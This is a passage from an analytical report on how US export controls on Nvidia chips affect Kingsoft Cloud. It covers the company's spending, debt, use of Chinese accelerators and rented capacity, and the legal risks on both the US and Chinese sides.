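| Period | Capital expenditure | Depreciation | AI gross billing | Rule changes |
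|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Less than half of 2025 | — | — | October: A800 and H800 cut off |
| 2024 | — | 1,090 | 474 in the fourth quarter | December: limits on memory and chipmaking tools |
| First half of 2025 | 4,946, with leases | 931 | about 1,254 | April: H20 needs a licence |
| Second half of 2025 | at most about 3,400, with leases | 1,391 | about 1,708 | August: first H20 licences |
| First half of 2026 | 6,242, with leases | 1,783 | about 1,330 in the second quarter | January: H200 sales possible |
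| Third quarter of 2026 | about 6,200, cash only | 1,230 | 1,683 | None; rental rule follows in November |

The billing figure for late 2024 comes from Fintool, an investment research site. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates. Kingsoft Cloud (2026) reports that AI billing in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 95% higher than a year earlier, which makes it about RMB925 million. Rallies' *Kingsoft Cloud Billings Surge 120% to RMB782m* gives the third-quarter figure. The four quarters add up to RMB2,961 million, almost exactly the annual report's full-year figure of RMB2,961.7 million.

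The capital expenditure figure for late 2025 is less certain. Li said the RMB6.2 billion for the first half of 2026 was more than 75% of the total for 2025. If she used the same measure for both years, the 2025 total was at most RMB8.3 billion, which leaves no more than RMB3.4 billion for the second half of that year.

Kingsoft Cloud kept expanding after the US cut off the H20 in April 2025. It added about RMB2.8 billion of equipment that quarter, up from roughly RMB2.1 billion the quarter before. Some of those servers may already have been on order, but the company's AI billing then more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. To do that without any new supply of accelerators for a year and a half, it would have needed a very large reserve or capacity rented from others.

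Of the figures in the table, the slowdown in late 2025 comes closest to suggesting a shortage. At the time, the H20 was legal again under US rules, but Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Kingsoft Cloud ended the year with more than twice the cash it had at the start, so a lack of money does not explain the slowdown well. The company may have been unable to find chips it was allowed and willing to buy. It may also have needed time to install what it had bought in the first half. Because its purchases are uneven, two half-years are not much evidence of a trend.

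Spending then recovered. The third-quarter figure of RMB6.2 billion leaves out leases, so the increase from earlier periods was larger than it looks. Property and equipment grew by RMB7.0 billion in the quarter, and adding back RMB1.2 billion of depreciation suggests that the company added about RMB8.2 billion of equipment, including leases. This method is rough, since it gives RMB5.4 billion for the first half of 2026, when the company reported RMB6.2 billion. Even so, Kingsoft Cloud had probably used most of its RMB15 billion budget for the year by the end of September, before Nvidia stopped shipping.

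Higher prices account for part of the growth. Kingsoft Cloud told investors in August that it had raised its storage and computing prices enough to cover its own higher costs, and in some cases to earn more. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company attributed the third-quarter improvement in its gross margin over the previous quarter mainly to new prices on existing AI contracts. AI billing can therefore rise without new chips, and capital expenditure can rise simply because each server costs more.

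Kingsoft Cloud's server count rose by only about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, to 102,900, while the company spent RMB6.2 billion. It was probably retiring cheap older machines as it added expensive AI servers. The count treats both alike, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power grew. Neither the count nor the spending figures in these accounts show whether the servers contain Nvidia or Chinese chips, and billing does not distinguish a chip bought in 2023 from one bought last month.

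### The cost in debt and interest

The expansion has left the company with much more debt. Its liabilities rose from RMB17.4 billion (about 65% of its assets) at the end of 2025 to RMB31.7 billion (78%) in September 2026. More than two-thirds of that increase came in the third quarter.

| Owed by Kingsoft Cloud (RMB billion) | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and other borrowings | 6.37 | 8.79 |
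| Amounts due to related parties | 2.93 | 5.41 |
| Other non-current liabilities | 2.65 | 7.44 |

Kingsoft Cloud does not name the related parties in its results, as 凤凰网 points out, or explain what the other non-current liabilities are. Xiaomi's leases and factoring in 2025 came to about RMB1.03 billion, roughly a third of what Kingsoft Cloud owed related parties at the end of that year. The rest must come from other related parties or other dealings with Xiaomi.

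Li told investors that cash from operations covered almost all of the third quarter's capital expenditure. This matches the figures, which show operating cash flow of RMB6.195 billion and capital expenditure of about RMB6.2 billion. But operating profit was only RMB47.9 million, or about RMB1.3 billion before depreciation, so nearly RMB5 billion of the cash came from elsewhere. The most likely sources are customer prepayments and bills the company had not yet paid, both of which raise operating cash flow. If customers did prepay on that scale, they in effect helped finance the servers, and Kingsoft Cloud now owes them computing power.

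Interest expense more than doubled in 2025, from RMB230 million to RMB498 million, and reached RMB525 million in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter it was RMB205 million, more than four times operating profit. The company named interest as one reason its net loss for the quarter widened to RMB118 million from RMB7.8 million a year earlier. Interest grew 50% over the year while AI billing grew 115%, so the burden could ease if the company finds paying customers for the new servers.

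Depreciation is the larger cost and has further to rise, because many of the servers added in the third quarter were in use for only part of that quarter. Third-quarter depreciation was RMB1.23 billion, about 7% of the average value of property and equipment. At the same rate, depreciation on the equipment held at the end of September would be about RMB1.5 billion a quarter, even if the company bought nothing more.

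## Chinese accelerators and rented capacity as substitutes

When Nvidia chips are hard to get, a Chinese cloud company can buy Chinese accelerators or rent machines in China or abroad. Kingsoft Cloud has told investors that it works with Chinese chips and rents capacity. Its statements about Chinese chips are short and don't include makers or quantities, so outsiders cannot tell how much Nvidia hardware it has replaced with them.

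### What the company has said about Chinese chips

The most substantial statement comes from Kingsoft Cloud's chief executive, Zou Tao, in *KC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said the company worked with "a leading domestic chip manufacturer" on a computing service that runs from the chips up to the applications. He said the service would advance the large-scale commercial use of Chinese AI computing and suit clients that want high security and control.

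The project is real, but "large-scale" describes its aim, and Zou gave no size. He also listed it under enterprise cloud, the dedicated-systems business. Kingsoft Cloud counts its AI billing in public cloud, so the project is weak evidence of which chips its AI customers rent.

Galaxy Stack is Kingsoft Cloud's software package for clients who want a private cloud on their own premises. Kingsoft Cloud's *KC Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) mentions a new version that supports several "mainstream" processor platforms and Chinese operating systems. These may be ordinary processors, not accelerators. Even if the call had named Hygon, it would still be unclear which kind was meant, because Hygon makes both.

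Galaxy Stack also received a compatibility certificate from a national testing centre, according to Kingsoft Cloud's 2025 sustainability report, but the company does not name an accelerator in that entry. Such certificates are weak evidence of use, because a product can pass without any customer using it on the tested chips. For example, Guangzhou's "Kunpeng + Ascend" innovation centre, which tests products on Huawei's processors and accelerators, has six racks of equipment and advertises that one test report can earn certificates from Huawei and several software companies.

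In August 2026, a senior vice president spoke of supporting more Chinese chips, probably meaning accelerators. Software support for these chips does not show how many the company has installed.

iTiger's *Kingsoft Cloud Q2 2025 Earnings Call Summary and Q&A Highlights* lists dependence on Chinese chips as a risk, but it does not attribute the point to management, and its figures are unreliable. It puts adjusted gross profit for the first half of 2025 at RMB2.28 billion, while the company reported RMB1.54 billion for the whole year.

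UCloud, a smaller rival of Kingsoft Cloud, has been more open about who makes its accelerators. TechNode reports that UCloud put servers with Hygon's accelerators on its public cloud, although neither company disclosed how many.

### What switching requires

Most developers write AI models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which handle much of the chip-specific detail. A common model may therefore run on a Huawei Ascend chip with few changes, using CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention, are harder to move because engineers have spent years tuning them for Nvidia's chips. Engineers have to rewrite them for Ascend, check that the results still match, and then make them faster.

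China Telecom's cloud business, ctyun, sells this work as a service. Its staff tune frameworks, data processing and individual operations, and can check chips, network, storage and containers for faults.

Support also varies by model. Huawei's list of models supported by MindIE-LLM, its software for running language models, separates those it has fully validated from those that merely work. One 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needs eight cards on one type of Ascend server or four on a newer type. It can run with 8-bit weights, but the list shows no support for a 4-bit weight format that would use about half the memory. A customer who relied on that format would need more hardware after moving to Ascend.

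Large jobs also need a fast network between chips. Chinese manufacturers have concentrated on "supernodes", which link hundreds or thousands of accelerators so closely that software can treat them as one machine. Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) announced an increase in the size of its supernode from 384 cards to 8,192. Sugon showed a Chinese-made cluster of 100,000 cards at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). To build such a cluster, a cloud company needs different servers and network equipment, and often more power, rather than just new cards for its Nvidia servers.

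Kingsoft Cloud then has to run both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. On its August 2025 call, it said it offers software for managing mixed resources. Such software can send each job to a suitable chip, but it cannot easily split one training run between Nvidia and Ascend chips, which use different communication software and run at different speeds. Customers waiting for Nvidia chips may be unable to use idle Ascend servers. Kingsoft Cloud says its varied customers let it shift computing power between them at off-peak times, but separate pools of chips would make that harder.

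### Why inference moves more easily

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a government research institute, estimates in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* that training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards. Inference and the training of small models can run in a centre with hundreds of petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second).

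Inference is easier than training to move off Nvidia hardware, and scale is only part of the reason. In training, one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others, and a small numerical error can spoil weeks of work. An inference server usually works alone or in a small group, so the operator can move one model at a time, compare its answers with those from Nvidia hardware, and switch users back to the Nvidia hardware if something goes wrong.

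Kingsoft Cloud's business was not well suited to this at first. On its third-quarter call in November 2025, the company said most of its AI demand still came from large customers training models, although it was shifting towards inference for a wider range of customers (Kingsoft Cloud, 2025). A year later, Zou described inference demand as fast-growing, according to ITBear. The company has not given a percentage for either use on these calls.

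Which chips Kingsoft Cloud can use also depends on how it sells inference. Some customers rent servers and run their own models on them, so they have to deal with the chip. Others pay by the token for access to a model that Kingsoft Cloud runs, which lets the company choose any chip that gives good enough speed and answers.

The token business is therefore where one would expect Chinese accelerators to help first, if Kingsoft Cloud had access to plenty of suitable ones. The business's revenue in April 2026 was 53 times that of January, from a small base, but Kingsoft Cloud said limited computing resources were holding it back. Chinese chips had evidently not removed the shortage by then, though the shortage could also have come from a lack of memory or complete servers.

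### How a Chinese chip compares with the H20

Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about five times the computing power of the H20 but only 80% of the memory bandwidth. The last column applies the earlier calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model to Huawei's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 57 |
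| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3.2 | 46 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1.6 | 23 |

Huawei announced the 950PR figures in September 2025 for a chip due in early 2026. It designed the chip for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, which need less memory bandwidth, and planned a sister chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth for late 2026. Judging by the specifications alone, the H20 is easier to replace in training than in answering a single user. But the software and networking problems hinder training more, and published peak figures don't measure how much of a chip's computing power a real program can use.

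### What limits the supply of Chinese chips

US controls restrict Chinese accelerators at two stages. The first is making the processor. Huawei has been unable to order openly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC since 2020, and its Chinese supplier, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC can still make chips like the 910C with older machines, but the process takes more steps and probably wastes more chips.

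The second limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Since December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have been able to get foreign HBM only from suppliers with US licences, and have otherwise had to use stockpiles or Chinese products. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, might produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Huawei has since announced its own HBM, which may ease the limit, but the modest bandwidth of its 950PR chip suggests that matching foreign memory is difficult.

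Estimates of total output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. The market researcher IDC later estimated that Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, or 41% of the Chinese market. Huawei supplied about half of those. IDC's total probably includes many smaller cards and chips made from stockpiled parts, so it does not directly contradict Kessler's figure.

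Kingsoft Cloud is at a disadvantage in competing for Chinese accelerators. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu all design accelerators and run clouds, so they can supply themselves first when chips are scarce. Kingsoft Cloud has to buy from one of these competitors or from an independent maker such as Cambricon or Hygon.

### The legal risk of using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that using certain Chinese accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, could break US export law, even inside China. BIS at first said in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about risk.

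US rules cover some foreign-made chips if the maker used American software or equipment. BIS reasons that an advanced Chinese chip very probably depended on one or the other, so its manufacturer would have needed a US licence to make it for Huawei. BIS presumes that there was no licence. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may knowingly buy, use, finance or service an item involved in such a violation. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance.

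The guidance named only Huawei's chips, but the same reasoning could apply to any Chinese accelerator above the US performance thresholds. The 910C scores well above them. A chip as weak as the H20 would not be covered, so the legal risk is greatest for the most powerful Chinese chips.

The prohibition applies to the goods regardless of who uses them, so Kingsoft Cloud would face this risk even without its Nasdaq listing. BIS can fine a company or cut it off from American technology. The listing makes a penalty more damaging because Kingsoft Cloud would have to explain a serious case to American investors. Its banks and auditors might also become more cautious.

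Refusing Chinese chips also carries a risk. On 21 May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might break China's law against foreign sanctions. Kingsoft Cloud, which is based in Beijing and has government clients, could hardly announce that it avoided Ascend chips on US advice. Saying little is safest under both countries' rules, which may be one reason the company did not name its "leading domestic chip manufacturer", though it may also have agreed to keep the name confidential.

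### Capacity rented in China

Kingsoft Cloud has said much more about renting capacity than about using Chinese accelerators. In the second half of 2024, it began to use other companies' machines through resource pools and profit-sharing deals. As of August 2025, it still owned most of its computing assets.

Zou later said the company tends to buy servers for large, reliable customers such as Xiaomi and to rent them for smaller or riskier ones. The chief financial officer, Li Yi, added that renting opened more supply channels, while buying gave the company more control over delivery and a larger share of the profit. In 2026 Zou said some former competitors had become partners, because demand so far exceeded supply that each had to make up for what the others lacked.

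In the second quarter of 2025, Kingsoft Cloud recorded a larger credit loss on advance payments to suppliers of certain servers, which means it doubted that it would recover all the money or receive the goods. The US had begun requiring licences for Nvidia H20 sales that April. In the third quarter, when the US began issuing those licences, the company reversed some credit losses. The timing is consistent with a disrupted Nvidia order, but the company did not name the chips or the cause, and a supplier's financial trouble would explain the loss equally well.

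Renting may give Kingsoft Cloud access to chips that their owner bought before a rule changed, but it does not increase the number of accelerators in China. The company has not said on these calls whether the rented machines contain Nvidia or Chinese chips.

### Capacity rented abroad

Kingsoft Cloud's descriptions of its infrastructure do not mention renting accelerators abroad. In its 2025 annual report, the company places its servers "primarily throughout China". That wording allows for some foreign servers, and the company describes its business as international, but neither is evidence of restricted chips overseas. The data centres that its sister company Kingsoft Office is setting up in Germany, Singapore and Japan are not evidence of this either. 财新网 mentions them as part of Kingsoft Office's expansion of its office software and does not refer to accelerators.

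The remote-access rule of November 2026 therefore removes an option for Kingsoft Cloud but does not reduce its known capacity. If the company wanted a large Nvidia cluster abroad, the supplier shipping the chips would need a US licence. The limit is low for the newest hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them, or 42 eight-chip servers, would reach it. Kingsoft Cloud could still rent a cluster below the limit to serve a few overseas customers, but it would be too small to replace the large training clusters the company runs at home.

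The rule may affect the company more through its customers. Chinese developers that lose access to foreign chips, as Moonshot AI did in Indonesia, will need computing power in China. That could let Kingsoft Cloud charge more for the servers it already has. It would also increase competition for the Chinese accelerators and rented machines the company needs to grow.
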